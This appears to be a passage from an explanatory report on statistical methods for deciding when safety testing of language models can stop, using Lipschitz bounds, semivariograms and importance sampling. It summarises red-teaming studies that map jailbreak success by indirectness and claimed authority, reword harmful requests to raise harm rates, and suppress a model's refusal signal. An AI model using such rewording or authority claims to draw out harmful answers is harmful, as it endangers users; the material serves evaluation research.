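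Step 3 plans for results that match the best find because they are the worst ones to get. A lower score would put a lower ceiling over the neighbouring prompts, and a higher score would improve the best find by at least as much as it raises the highest ceiling. For the two tested ends, the calculation gives

| Further tests | Possible miss, L = 1.6 | Loss, L = 1.6 | Possible miss, L = 8 | Loss, L = 8 |
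|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.44 | **0.84** |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

With an L of 1.6, the evaluator plans three tests, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and can run them in any order. Suppose the evaluator runs the middle one first. If it scores 0.1, the other two are still worth running. If it scores 0.4, only prompts between about 0.19 and 0.81 could do as well, so the evaluator moves the remaining two tests inwards, to about 0.34 and 0.66. If it scores 0.7, no untested prompt can score above 0.8, and the evaluator stops. If all three tests score 0.1, the evaluator also stops, knowing that no untested prompt scores above 0.3.

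Malladi proves that planning a fixed set of tests, running one and replanning is as good, in the worst case, as any more elaborate strategy. The proof depends on how little the searcher knows. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the searcher knows that the scores follow one of three specific curves, each with its peak in a different place. Trying the peaks one by one can take three tests, but one test at a point where all three curves differ identifies the right curve, and a second test then finds its peak. The earlier question that revealed a shared weakness was worth asking for the same reason.

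### More tests, then none

The number of planned tests depends on L in an unexpected way:

| L | Planned tests | Highest possible untested score if all of them score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, testing is worthwhile only if L is between 0.2 and 9. The number of planned tests rises from one to eight over that range, then drops straight to zero. In a 2025 version of the paper, Malladi calls this pattern cliff-shaped and connects it to studies of shoppers who give up when a large, unfamiliar selection overwhelms them.

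An evaluator stops at once for both the smallest and the largest L in the table, but for opposite reasons. When L is 0.1, the two results already show that no prompt scores above 0.15, and another test would cost more than resolving the remaining uncertainty is worth. When L is 20, the two results show almost nothing, because a prompt that scores 0.1 rules out a score of 1 only within a distance of 0.045. Eleven evenly spaced tests would cost 0.55 and lower the highest ceiling only from 1 to 0.93. More testing isn't worth that cost, even though the model may be as dangerous as the scale allows. A report that testing "stopped under the rule after two clean results" would be true in both cases, so the evaluator also has to state the remaining ceiling.

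The plan for an L of 8 has a different weakness. The highest ceiling stays at 1 through the first three tests, so an evaluator who looks only one test ahead would never start. The plan first yields a net gain at six tests and does best at eight. If a deadline stops testing after four, the evaluator has spent 0.2 and some untested prompt could still score 0.99.

The value of L above which the evaluator gives up depends on the cost of a test. At the pharmacist's price of $4 a test, which came to 0.004 in harm score, an L of 20 justifies 49 tests, and the evaluator gives up only when L exceeds about 102. Giving up also makes sense only when many untested prompts remain. If ten remain and each test costs 0.05, testing them all costs 0.5 and leaves nothing to miss, which is better than a loss of 0.9 from stopping. At that cost, an evaluator with fewer than 18 prompts left should be prepared to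 test every one, however large L is.

### What each extra attribute costs

The most serious practical problem with the method is that real prompts differ in more than one way. Suppose first that they vary along a single dimension, all tested prompts score 0.1, L is 2, and the evaluator wants to rule out any score above 0.5. Each test rules this out within (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2 on either side, a stretch of length 0.4, so three tests can cover the whole interval.

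With several attributes, let the distance between two prompts be the largest difference in any one attribute. For two attributes, each test clears a square with sides of 0.4, and the evaluator needs 3 × 3 = 9 tests. Five attributes require 243 tests, and ten require 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which would cost about $4,100 at seven cents each or about $236,000 at $4 each.

A cleverer arrangement of the tests can't reduce these numbers. With ten attributes, there are 59,049 prompts whose attributes are all exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, and any two of them are at least 0.5 apart. A test clears a region only 0.4 across, so each of these prompts needs its own test.

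Small changes in L also matter far more as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes require 1,024 tests if L is 1 instead of 2, and almost 10 million if L is 4.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, show which models are the hardest to certify. They study searches that may stop only when they can guarantee that the best find is within ε of the true maximum. Ceilings of this kind date from 1972, when Piyavskii and Shubert used them to search for a maximum. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, for a known L and d attributes, the number of tests needed is nearly proportional to

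∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ

Here f(x) is the score of prompt x, and the integral adds up contributions from all the prompts. A prompt that scores far below the maximum contributes little, because testing it rules out a wide area around it. If every prompt has the same score, every contribution is as large as it can be, and the total grows like (L/ε)ᵈ. In that case any single test finds the maximum, but only a fine grid of tests can prove that no untested prompt scores higher.

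A uniformly safe model therefore takes the most tests to certify, and finding a failure reduces the number needed. Suppose the evaluator wants to be sure that nothing beats the best find by more than 0.4. With a best find of 0.1 and ten attributes, this takes the 59,049 tests. With a best find of 0.3, the evaluator only has to rule out scores above 0.7. Each test that scores 0.1 then clears a region 0.6 across, so 1,024 such tests are enough.

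Describing prompts by fewer attributes can save tests, but it makes the bound harder to believe. If the adult and infant questions about paracetamol have the same attributes, the distance between them is 0, and the bound rules out one being safe and the other dangerous, whatever the value of L. Malladi shows that the main result still holds under a weaker assumption, that prompts within some distance δ of each other differ by at most a fixed amount ε, which permits sudden jumps. If prompts within 0.125 of each other can differ by 0.2, a prompt next to one that scored 0.1 could still score 0.3, and no number of clean neighbours would lower that limit.

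Planning also becomes harder with more attributes. Malladi's exact method for a finite pool compares all possible sets of tests. Choosing eight prompts from 500 means comparing more than 90 quadrillion sets, so in practice an evaluator would have to use a roughly even spread of prompts instead.

### When the evaluator knows a failure exists

Sometimes a user reports a dangerous answer but hasn't kept the prompt. In *Rediscovery*, Banchio and Malladi (2025) study a searcher in this position, who knows L and knows that some prompt on a line scores 1, but not which one. The searcher's payoff is the highest score found minus the cost of the tests. Banchio and Malladi don't need a penalty for missed failures, because there is now something to find even in the worst case.

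If a tested prompt scores z, the reported failure must be at least (1 − z)/L away from it. The search window is now the set of prompts that could still be the reported failure, and each test rules out part of it.

Suppose L is 1 and a test costs 0.3. The best plan begins with a test at 0.4 and stops if the score is 0.6 or more. If the score is 0.5, the reported failure must lie between 0.9 and 1, so a test at 0.95 will score at least 0.95. The evaluator continues because the second test raises the best score by at least 0.45, which is more than its cost of 0.3. The stopping threshold has risen from 0.6 to 0.95. A first score of 0.6 is less informative, because the failure could then be at 0 or anywhere from 0.8 upwards, and the evaluator might search on the wrong side. This plan guarantees 0.3 after costs. Committing in advance to one test in the middle guarantees 0.2, and committing to two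 tests guarantees 0.15.

The disappointing first result made further testing more attractive, as it did when one of ten drug questions was sure to fail. In this setting the evaluator can work along the line from one end to the other and stop at the first score that reaches the current threshold, which rises after each miss. The next decision depends only on the length of the remaining window. The last find is always the best, so the evaluator never returns to an earlier one. Banchio and Malladi note that none of these properties holds in Malladi's original model, where there may be nothing to find.

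The interval with two tested ends illustrates the difference. If both ends score 0.5 instead of 0.1, with L at 1.6 and tests costing 0.05 as before, the evaluator again plans three tests and begins in the middle.

- If the middle prompt scores 0, no untested prompt can score above 0.65. The evaluator stops and keeps one of the earlier finds.
- If it scores 0.5, an untested prompt could still score 0.9, and the evaluator continues.
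- If it scores 0.9, at most 0.1 remains to be gained, and the evaluator stops.

Both a very low and a very high score end this search, so no single threshold can describe when to stop.

Elimination works only if the report is accurate, the model hasn't changed since, and the missing prompt lies within the range the evaluator is searching. Test results can sometimes reveal that one of these conditions doesn't hold or that L is wrong. In the example with an L of 1, a first score of 0.2 at position 0.4 would put the reported failure at least 0.8 away, which is off the line. Either L is at least 1.33 or something is wrong with the report. Without a known failure, clean results never produce this contradiction. The result also covers only a single attribute, so it doesn't remove the extra testing that ten attributes require.

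### Where L comes from

Test results can show that an assumed L is too low, but they can't show that it is high enough. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) explains that L limits the differences between all pairs of points, including unsampled ones. The two end prompts in the example both scored 0.1, so the steepest observed change is 0. An evaluator who set L to 0 would conclude that every prompt scores 0.1 and stop testing. Maximum likelihood leads to the same mistake when it gives an infinite length-scale after a run of identical scores.

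Keslin instead calculates a lower confidence bound on L and proves that it approaches L as the number of randomly placed tests grows. An evaluator could use this bound as an estimate of L and adjust the confidence level to make an overestimate more likely. But the proof concerns the limit of many tests, and an evaluator deciding whether to stop early has few.

Keslin's method allows for random variation, which the examples above ignore. It assumes that each tested point has at least four normally distributed results. For each untested point, it considers all the functions that obey the bound and put that point above the cutoff. It rules the point out only if every one of these functions fits the observed averages too poorly. For language models, this means scoring several responses to each prompt, and the assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful when nearly all the scores are 0.

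The search method in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates L from randomly chosen tests as it runs, and eventually gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. This helps an evaluator decide where to look, but not determine when the search is close to the maximum. Bachoc and colleagues suspect from their results that no method can both learn L and guarantee how close it is to the maximum.

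Even the true L can be too large to be useful. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large, even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. Suppose the adult question about paracetamol scores 0, the infant question scores 0.7, and the distance between them is 0.04. Then L is at least 17.5. On the unit interval with tests costing 0.05, this is well above the threshold of 9, so that one pair of questions would make the evaluator give up on all the others. Whether language models allow any L small enough to be useful is a separate empirical question.

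### Compared with a Gaussian process

Engineers who tune machinery have already argued over which of the two assumptions is safer. They search for good settings while avoiding any that could damage the equipment, and commonly use a Gaussian process to predict which settings are safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, identify two problems with this. Most software replaces the valid margin of error with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, so safety is no longer guaranteed. The valid margin also requires an upper limit on the RKHS norm, which measures how much a function varies overall, as judged by the chosen kernel. In their simulations, both the rule of thumb and a wrong limit led to safety violations.

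*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposes using the Gaussian process only to choose promising settings, and using the Lipschitz constant L and a bound on the noise to decide which are safe. It argues that engineers can often work out L from physics or detailed simulations, but reports no known practical case in which anyone has turned realistic prior knowledge into a concrete bound on the norm through one of the standard formulas for it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) disputes this advantage, arguing that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. The objection seems right for language models, because there is no physics of prompts from which to derive L, and results from earlier models give only lower bounds on it.

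A Gaussian process needs more assumptions than a Lipschitz bound, which needs only L, but it gives the average gain from each test rather than just a ceiling. The two approaches also go wrong in different ways. In the earlier example, the Gaussian process made an untested topic look not worth a $4 test. Under a Lipschitz bound, a topic far from every tested prompt has a ceiling of 1, so it is among the first to test, even if nobody thinks a failure there is likely.

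Assuming too much similarity makes the evaluator stop too early with either method. In the example with two tested ends, an evaluator who uses an L of 1.6 when the true value is 8 stops after three clean tests and reports that no prompt scores above 0.3, even though one could score 1.

Assuming too little similarity has less predictable effects. With a Gaussian process, it led to one unnecessary test in the earlier two-prompt example. With a Lipschitz bound, an evaluator who sets L to 8 when its true value is 1.6 runs up to eight tests instead of three. But one who sets L to 20 runs none, and leaves a possible score of 0.9 that three clean tests would have lowered to 0.3. An overestimate of L never makes the reported ceiling false, but an evaluator who chooses a large L to be safe may run no tests at all.

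In *Space Exploration*, Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026) combine the two kinds of assumption. In their model, payoffs follow a random walk along the line of options, so the searcher can assign probabilities to them, but each step has a maximum size. They could only partly describe the best search strategy. In a controlled experiment, people largely searched as the model predicts and adjusted to how strongly payoffs were correlated.

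An evaluator who can't defend a particular value of L can still work out which values would support a conclusion. Suppose the prompts at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all score 0.1. Every untested prompt is within 0.125 of one of these, so no prompt can score above 0.5 if L is at most 0.4/0.125 = 3.2. Critics can look for a pair of prompts 0.1 apart whose scores differ by more than 0.32, since a single such pair would show that L is higher than 3.2.

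## Testing whether similar prompts behave alike

A single pair of similar prompts with very different scores can refute a Lipschitz bound, but an evaluator who wants to save tests also needs to know how alike similar prompts usually are. Smoothness comes in three strengths:

- Outcomes are *correlated* if prompts a short distance apart differ less, on average, than prompts far apart.
- Outcomes are *continuous* if the difference between two prompts shrinks to nothing as the distance between them does.
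- Outcomes are *Lipschitz* if two prompts at distance d never differ by more than L times d, for some fixed L.

Correlation is enough for deciding where to test next. The adult and infant questions about paracetamol can still have opposite outcomes, as long as most pairs of prompts that close together agree. Continuity rules out sudden jumps, but it doesn't establish how close two prompts must be before one can stand in for the other. The evaluator needs to know L to put an upper limit on an untested prompt's score.

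### Continuous but not Lipschitz

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives an economic explanation of why AI systems can answer one question well and a similar one badly. In the model, questions lie along a line, and the correct answer changes along it as a Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps. For two questions at distance d, the difference between the correct answers has mean 0 and variance d, so its typical size is √d.

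At a distance of 0.01, the answers typically differ by 0.1, and at 0.0001 they differ by 0.01. The difference shrinks to zero as the distance does, so the landscape is continuous, and nearby answers are correlated. But the slope between the two questions rises from 10 to 100 and keeps rising at shorter distances, so no Lipschitz constant L is large enough to bound it. A Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−d/ℓ) behaves the same way at short distances, so an evaluator who uses one can't also assume a Lipschitz bound on the same scores.

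Gans chose Brownian motion for its simple mathematics, not because real questions follow it. The AI in the model has the correct answers at scattered points and draws straight lines between them. If the nearest known points are at distances a and b on either side of a question, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). This expected error never changes by more than the distance moved, so it is Lipschitz with L = 1, even though the errors on individual questions are as jagged as the answers. A smooth map of average reliability can therefore hide abrupt differences between neighbouring questions.

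### Gaps between tests

Gans also shows how average spacing can mislead. Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The average gap that a random user meets is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Here CV is 3/5, so the user meets an average gap of 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and this average is twice the ordinary one.

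In Gans's model, the supports of the bridge are questions the AI can answer. The same arithmetic applies if the supports are prompts an evaluator has tested. An evaluator who writes whatever tests are convenient may produce twenty versions of a question they know well and two on a subject they don't. The average gap between neighbouring tests is then small, even though most of the space lies in a few long gaps. If every test scored 0.1 and L were 0.1 per metre, no prompt in a short gap could score above 0.2, but one in a long gap could score 0.5.

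An additional test helps most in the middle of the longest gap. With gaps of 8 and 2 metres, halving the longer one leaves gaps of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and a random user falls in a gap that averages 3.6 metres. Halving the shorter one leaves gaps of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and that average is 6.6 metres. The ordinary average is 3.3 metres in both cases, so it doesn't show which choice is better.

These figures assume that users' prompts fall evenly along the line. If users mostly ask the questions that the evaluator tested most, the effect shrinks or reverses. Gans recommends weighting results by actual usage where the data exist. When prompts vary in several ways, random users' prompts still fall disproportionately in large untested regions, but the simple factor for the error may not hold.

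### A pilot study

An evaluator can measure how alike similar prompts are before relying on it:

1. Choose a distance measure and about six distances. At each distance, draw 50 pairs of prompts from the kind of prompts the evaluator hopes to skip.
2. Sample each prompt 20 times and calculate the share of harmful responses.
3. For each pair, take half the squared difference between the two shares and subtract the part due to sampling noise.
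4. Average the results at each distance and plot them against distance.

Geostatisticians call this plot a semivariogram and use it to predict quantities such as ore grades between the places they have sampled. Mohammadi (2026), in *Kriging and Gaussian processes*, explains how it relates to the Gaussian process. If the curve levels off at a plateau, then

correlation at distance d = 1 − (height at d) / (height of the plateau)

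Noise matters because two prompts with the same harm probability will often produce different shares. If a prompt gives a harmful share p in m responses, an unbiased estimate of the noise variance in that share is

p(1 − p)/(m − 1)

The evaluator subtracts the average of the two prompts' noise variances from half the squared difference in their failure rates. For example, if one prompt fails 4 times out of 20 and the other fails once, half the squared difference is 0.0113 and the correction is 0.0055, so about half of the apparent difference is noise. Some pairs will come out negative and should stay in the average, because replacing them with zeros would make prompts look less alike than they are. The correction is impossible with only one response per prompt, because the formula divides by zero.

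The numbers in this table are invented:

| Distance | Half the mean squared difference | After subtracting noise | Correlation | Largest difference in any pair | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 22.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2 |
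| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

The outcomes here are clearly correlated at short distances. Beyond 0.2, a result on one prompt gives little information about another.

### Reading the jump near zero

A curve through the corrected values in the table meets the vertical axis at about 0.008, a fifth of the plateau, rather than at the origin. Geostatisticians call such a jump a nugget, and Mohammadi says it can come from measurement error or from real variation over distances shorter than the sampling can resolve.

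The evaluator has already removed the noise from sampling responses, so any remaining measurement error must come from something that repeats, such as a judge that consistently misreads the answers to one prompt. A person could reveal this kind of error by relabeling the responses for the closest pairs. The evaluator can look for real variation by testing even closer pairs, such as questions that differ by one word. *A "Rosetta Stone" for Studies of Spatial Variation in Astrophysical Data* (2024) points out that the plot can't detect variation finer than the smallest separation between observations.

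If the jump is real, the correlation never exceeds 0.8, however close two prompts are. In the earlier two-prompt example, stopping after one test was right only if the correlation was above 0.865, so no pair on this map would meet that threshold. A Gaussian process can include such a jump, but software that leaves it out will understate the uncertainty about the nearest neighbours of a tested prompt.

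If the jump disappears, the shape of the curve near zero helps to distinguish a landscape that is only continuous from one that also has a Lipschitz bound. For a Brownian landscape, which is continuous but has no Lipschitz bound, the height at distance d is d/2, so halving the distance halves the height. Under a Lipschitz bound with constant L, the height is at most L²d²/2, so halving the distance divides this limit by four.

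A curve that starts out flat can't establish the bound, because the curve averages over pairs while the bound must hold for every pair. Suppose 99 out of 100 pairs at a distance of 0.04 behave identically, and in the last pair one prompt never fails and the other fails 70% of the time. Half the mean squared difference in failure rate is only 0.00245, but the last pair requires L to be at least 17.5.

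The steepest slope in the table, 22.5, is likewise only a lower limit on L. The pilot covered 300 pairs out of about 50 million in a pool of 10,000 prompts, and any untested pair could be steeper. Noise can also make the observed slope too high. One prompt in the steepest pair might have failed 9 times out of 20 and the other 0 times out of 20, and picking the largest of 50 differences favours pairs in which chance widened the gap. The evaluator should retest that pair with fresh responses before using its slope. If even half of the difference remains, L is at least 11. For prompts that vary along one attribute, with tests costing 0.05, the worst-case rule abandoned testing once L was above 9.

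### How much a pilot costs

The pilot in the table needs 12,000 responses, which would cost $840 at seven cents each. Having the pharmacist read them all at $4 each would cost $48,000, so an automated judge would have to grade most of them. A cheaper design samples 100 prompts 20 times each, for $140, and compares every prompt with every other. This gives 4,950 pairs, but many share a prompt, and few are likely to contain two similar prompts.

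Fifty pairs per distance may also be too few. According to *A Statistical Learning View of Simple Kriging* (2022), the variance of each plotted height is 2 × height²/n for n pairs if the scores follow a normal distribution. With 50 pairs, the standard error is then 20% of the height. Harmful responses are usually too rare for this formula to apply. Suppose 4% of prompts always produce a harmful response, the rest never do, and the 4% are scattered at random. The standard error with 50 pairs is then 49% of the height, and reducing it to 20% takes about 300 pairs.

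The pilot also can't measure similarity on a model that never fails. If every response is harmless, the plotted height is zero at all distances, which is consistent with any correlation. The evaluator would have to run the pilot on an earlier model that did fail and assume that the new model's failures would cluster the same way.

### Comparing distance measures

The plot depends on the distance measure, so an evaluator should compare several measures on the same results. One way is to set aside some tested prompts, predict each one's harm probability from its nearest neighbours among the rest, and see which measure gives the smallest errors. The held-out prompts should not include reworded versions of the others, because matching near-copies is easy and gives little evidence of how well a measure works on new prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater avoided this overlap in their search for hidden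 failures by keeping all prompts with the same intent on the same side of the split.

The table gives the number of hidden failures in the top tenth of each ranking, relative to random choice:

| How they ranked the prompts | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Similarity to the five nearest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
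| Linear model using embeddings and features of the text | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Decision trees using the same information | 2.54 | 1.87 |

Prompt length worked on one model but was worse than chance on the other. With decision trees, embeddings alone scored about the same as text features alone on Qwen (2.44 and 2.48), but clearly higher on Gemma (1.73 and 1.12). The differences between the better methods are too small to rank them, since the 95% confidence interval for the decision trees on Gemma runs from 1.34 to 2.36.

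A distance measure should also predict which prompts behave alike better than the family label does. Close prompts usually share a topic, so they may behave alike only because of the topic. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, using 66 models' results on standard ability tests. They paired prompts with close neighbours in embedding space and counted how often a model got both right or both wrong. They then replaced each neighbour with a random, equally difficult prompt from the same category.

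On graduate-level science questions, models had the same outcome on 58.2% of the neighbouring pairs and 57.7% of the replacement pairs. On a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 64.2% and 64.0%, and on mathematics both were 62.5%. Once category and difficulty were known, closeness added almost nothing to predictions of whether two prompts would have the same outcome. The best encoder also varied from test to test. The encoder whose distances correlated best with behaviour on the science questions (0.15) had a correlation of −0.04 on mathematics.

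*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found even less similarity within families. It gave 18 models 136 families of four closely related tasks, with six attempts at each task. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task, which had 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three tasks combined. In that family, other models' results on the same prompt would have predicted a model's failures far better than its own results on similar prompts. Huang and colleagues also found that other models' results were more useful than results on similar prompts when they estimated how often a model misjudged harmful content.

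Both studies measured ability rather than harm. Harmful answers might cluster more, because a model that fails to recognise one kind of harmful request may comply with many versions of it. Broadwater and Broadwater found some support for such clustering, but they didn't use matched pairs to separate the effect of distance from that of topic.

### Evidence that failures cluster

Munshi and colleagues produced the most detailed map of harmful behaviour, and they argue that failures form large connected regions. They started with 100 prompts and made 15,000 queries to each model to fill a 25-by-25 grid, with indirectness and claimed authority as its axes. At each step, the search picked a stored prompt, altered it, and scored the response. It kept the new prompt only if that prompt scored higher than the one already in its grid cell.

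| Model | Filled cells, out of 625 | Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

For Llama-3-8B, almost the whole explored area is one region of failure. The 93.9% is not a failure rate, though, because each cell keeps only the worst prompt found, and the search made about 38 queries for every filled cell. If just 7% of prompts scored above 0.5 and were scattered at random, 38 tries would find at least one in about 94% of cells. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 66 queries per filled cell, a rate of about 1.5% would be enough to match that model's figure. The real search did not spread its queries evenly, so these rates are only illustrative, but they show that a map of worst cases can look like a solid region even if the scores of neighbouring prompts are unrelated.

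Keeping the worst prompt makes the result for GPT-5-Mini more reassuring, since none of its 15,000 queries scored above the cutoff. However, its filled cells averaged 0.47, and the highest scored exactly 0.50. At least 70% of them must have scored 0.4 or more, so a slightly lower cutoff would have put most of them above it. The 0.50 maximum may also come from the scoring method. The listed settings appear to give half the weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes, in which case a response that both judges consider safe can't score above 0.5.

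The positions on the map are uncertain too. GPT-5-Mini assigned the coordinates, helped rewrite the prompts, and was one of the three models under test. If it scores a prompt's claimed authority wrongly, the prompt lands in the wrong cell, which can blur a real boundary or create a false one. Munshi and colleagues don't report how often people would agree with its coordinates.

Empty cells, which make up 64% of the grid for GPT-OSS-20B, are not evidence of safety. The model's 146 failing cells are 64% of the filled cells but 23% of all cells. Most empty cells are probably untested, but some may have received only harmless responses, because the settings list a minimum score of 0.05 for filling a cell.

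Even this map of worst cases contains abrupt changes. Llama-3-8B scores near 1 almost everywhere, but its scores drop in narrow bands where the claimed authority is about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.8. All three models have such bands. For GPT-OSS-20B, failing and safe cells are intermixed, and Munshi and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can switch the model between safe and failing behavior. They nevertheless describe the results as continuous surfaces and estimate a Lipschitz constant of 6.75 for Llama-3-8B.

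An L of 6.75 would be small enough to use if it were the true value for distances on the grid. A prompt that scored 0.1 would rule out scores above 0.5 within a distance of 0.059, or about one and a half cells, and 81 such tests could cover the whole grid. But an estimate from observed scores can be too low. Two prompts in the same cell can behave in opposite ways, and an archive that stores only the worse one won't show the difference. Such a pair could be almost no distance apart on the grid, which would require a very large L.

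The map's patterns partly carry over between models. Munshi and colleagues ran shorter searches on five other models and compared which cells each search had filled. For any two models, the cells filled for both made up 48% to 69% of the cells filled for either. If each search had filled its cells at random, the figure would be about 14%. Some of the overlap probably comes from the shared search method, which tends to produce prompts in the same parts of the grid.

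To test whether neighbouring prompts fail together, researchers could keep every score and compare the scores of prompts in the same cell with those of prompts in distant cells. They would also need to draw the prompts in each cell at random, because a search that repeatedly alters its most successful prompts fills neighbouring cells with variants of the same attack.

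## Where similar prompts behave differently

Rewording one request many times shows how differently a model can respond to similar prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 309 harmful requests. They first compared different responses to the same prompt.

The researchers sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so each request gets one fixed response. They then drew 10,000 random responses to each request. A judge model scored every response, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

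| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary test would have found five failures, while repeated sampling found about 230. Many of these may be very rare, because even a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged one in 7,400 harmless responses, a perfectly safe model would also appear to fail on 74% of requests. The 17.9% result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, at least on that model's refusals. If false flags were spread evenly across requests, that result would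 allow no more than about one per 50,000 responses.

More samples would solve this problem, which isn't one of similarity because the prompts are identical. But at seven cents a response, it costs $700 on average to get the first harmful response when the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000.

### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model by partly suppressing the internal signal that accompanies refusals, so the copy gives harmful answers far more often. They then sample from the copy and correct for the alteration:

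harm probability = average of h × (chance of the response from the original) / (chance of the response from the copy)

Here h is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 if it doesn't, and the fraction is the response's weight.

Suppose the original model has two possible harmful responses to a prompt, A with a probability of 0.00008 and B with a probability of 0.00002, so the harm probability is 0.0001. If the copy gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, both have a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. By comparison, 500 samples from the original model have a 95% chance of including no harmful response.

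The method becomes unreliable if the copy rarely produces one of the original's harmful responses. If the copy gave B only once in 100,000 tries, 500 samples would almost always miss it, and the estimate would be a fifth too low. In the 0.5% of sets of 500 samples that included B, its weight of 2 would push the estimate to about 40 times the true value.

Angell and colleagues limit this error by keeping the copy close to the original model, for instance by switching back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because direct sampling then usually finds nothing. The method also requires the model's weights, so evaluators with only API access can't use it.

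### Twenty-five rewrites of the same request

Another model, Grok-3, refused to rewrite four of the requests and wrote 25 ordinary rewrites of each of the other 309. The table shows the estimates for two randomly chosen requests. Its last column gives the smallest Lipschitz constant that would permit each change if the original and the rewrite were 0.04 apart, a distance chosen only for illustration.

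| Request and model | Original | Worst of 25 rewrites | Ratio | Smallest L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 300 million | 0.04 |
| First, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| First, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | – | 3.5 |
| Second, Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 200,000 | 4.7 |
| Second, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 2 million | 7 |
| Second, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 2,250 | 11 |

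The largest ratio requires one of the smallest values of L, and the smallest ratio requires the largest L. A Lipschitz bound limits differences, so even a fairly strict one allows a rise from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. The change from 0.0002 to 0.45 requires a much larger L. In the earlier example with one attribute and tests costing 0.05, the worst-case rule stopped testing once L was above 9.

A change within the bound can still matter. If a million people sent the rewrite with a harm probability of 0.0015, about 1,500 would get a harmful answer, whereas almost certainly none would if they sent the original. For the same L, ruling out harm probabilities above 0.001, rather than above 0.5, requires placing tests about 500 times closer together.

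These figures are also only for the worst of 25 rewrites. If the logarithms of the rewrites' harm probabilities followed a bell curve centred on the original's, the highest of 25 would be about two standard deviations above the original on average. A 2,250-fold rise for the worst rewrite would then imply a rise of about 50-fold for a rewrite one standard deviation above the original, which is still a large effect for a change in wording.

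Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates could exaggerate the effect, so Angell and colleagues checked it on 100 of the requests by directly sampling 100 responses per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. So the differences are real, although some of the rewrites soften the request. One drops the user's stated intention to commit violence, which may be a good reason for a model to answer it differently.

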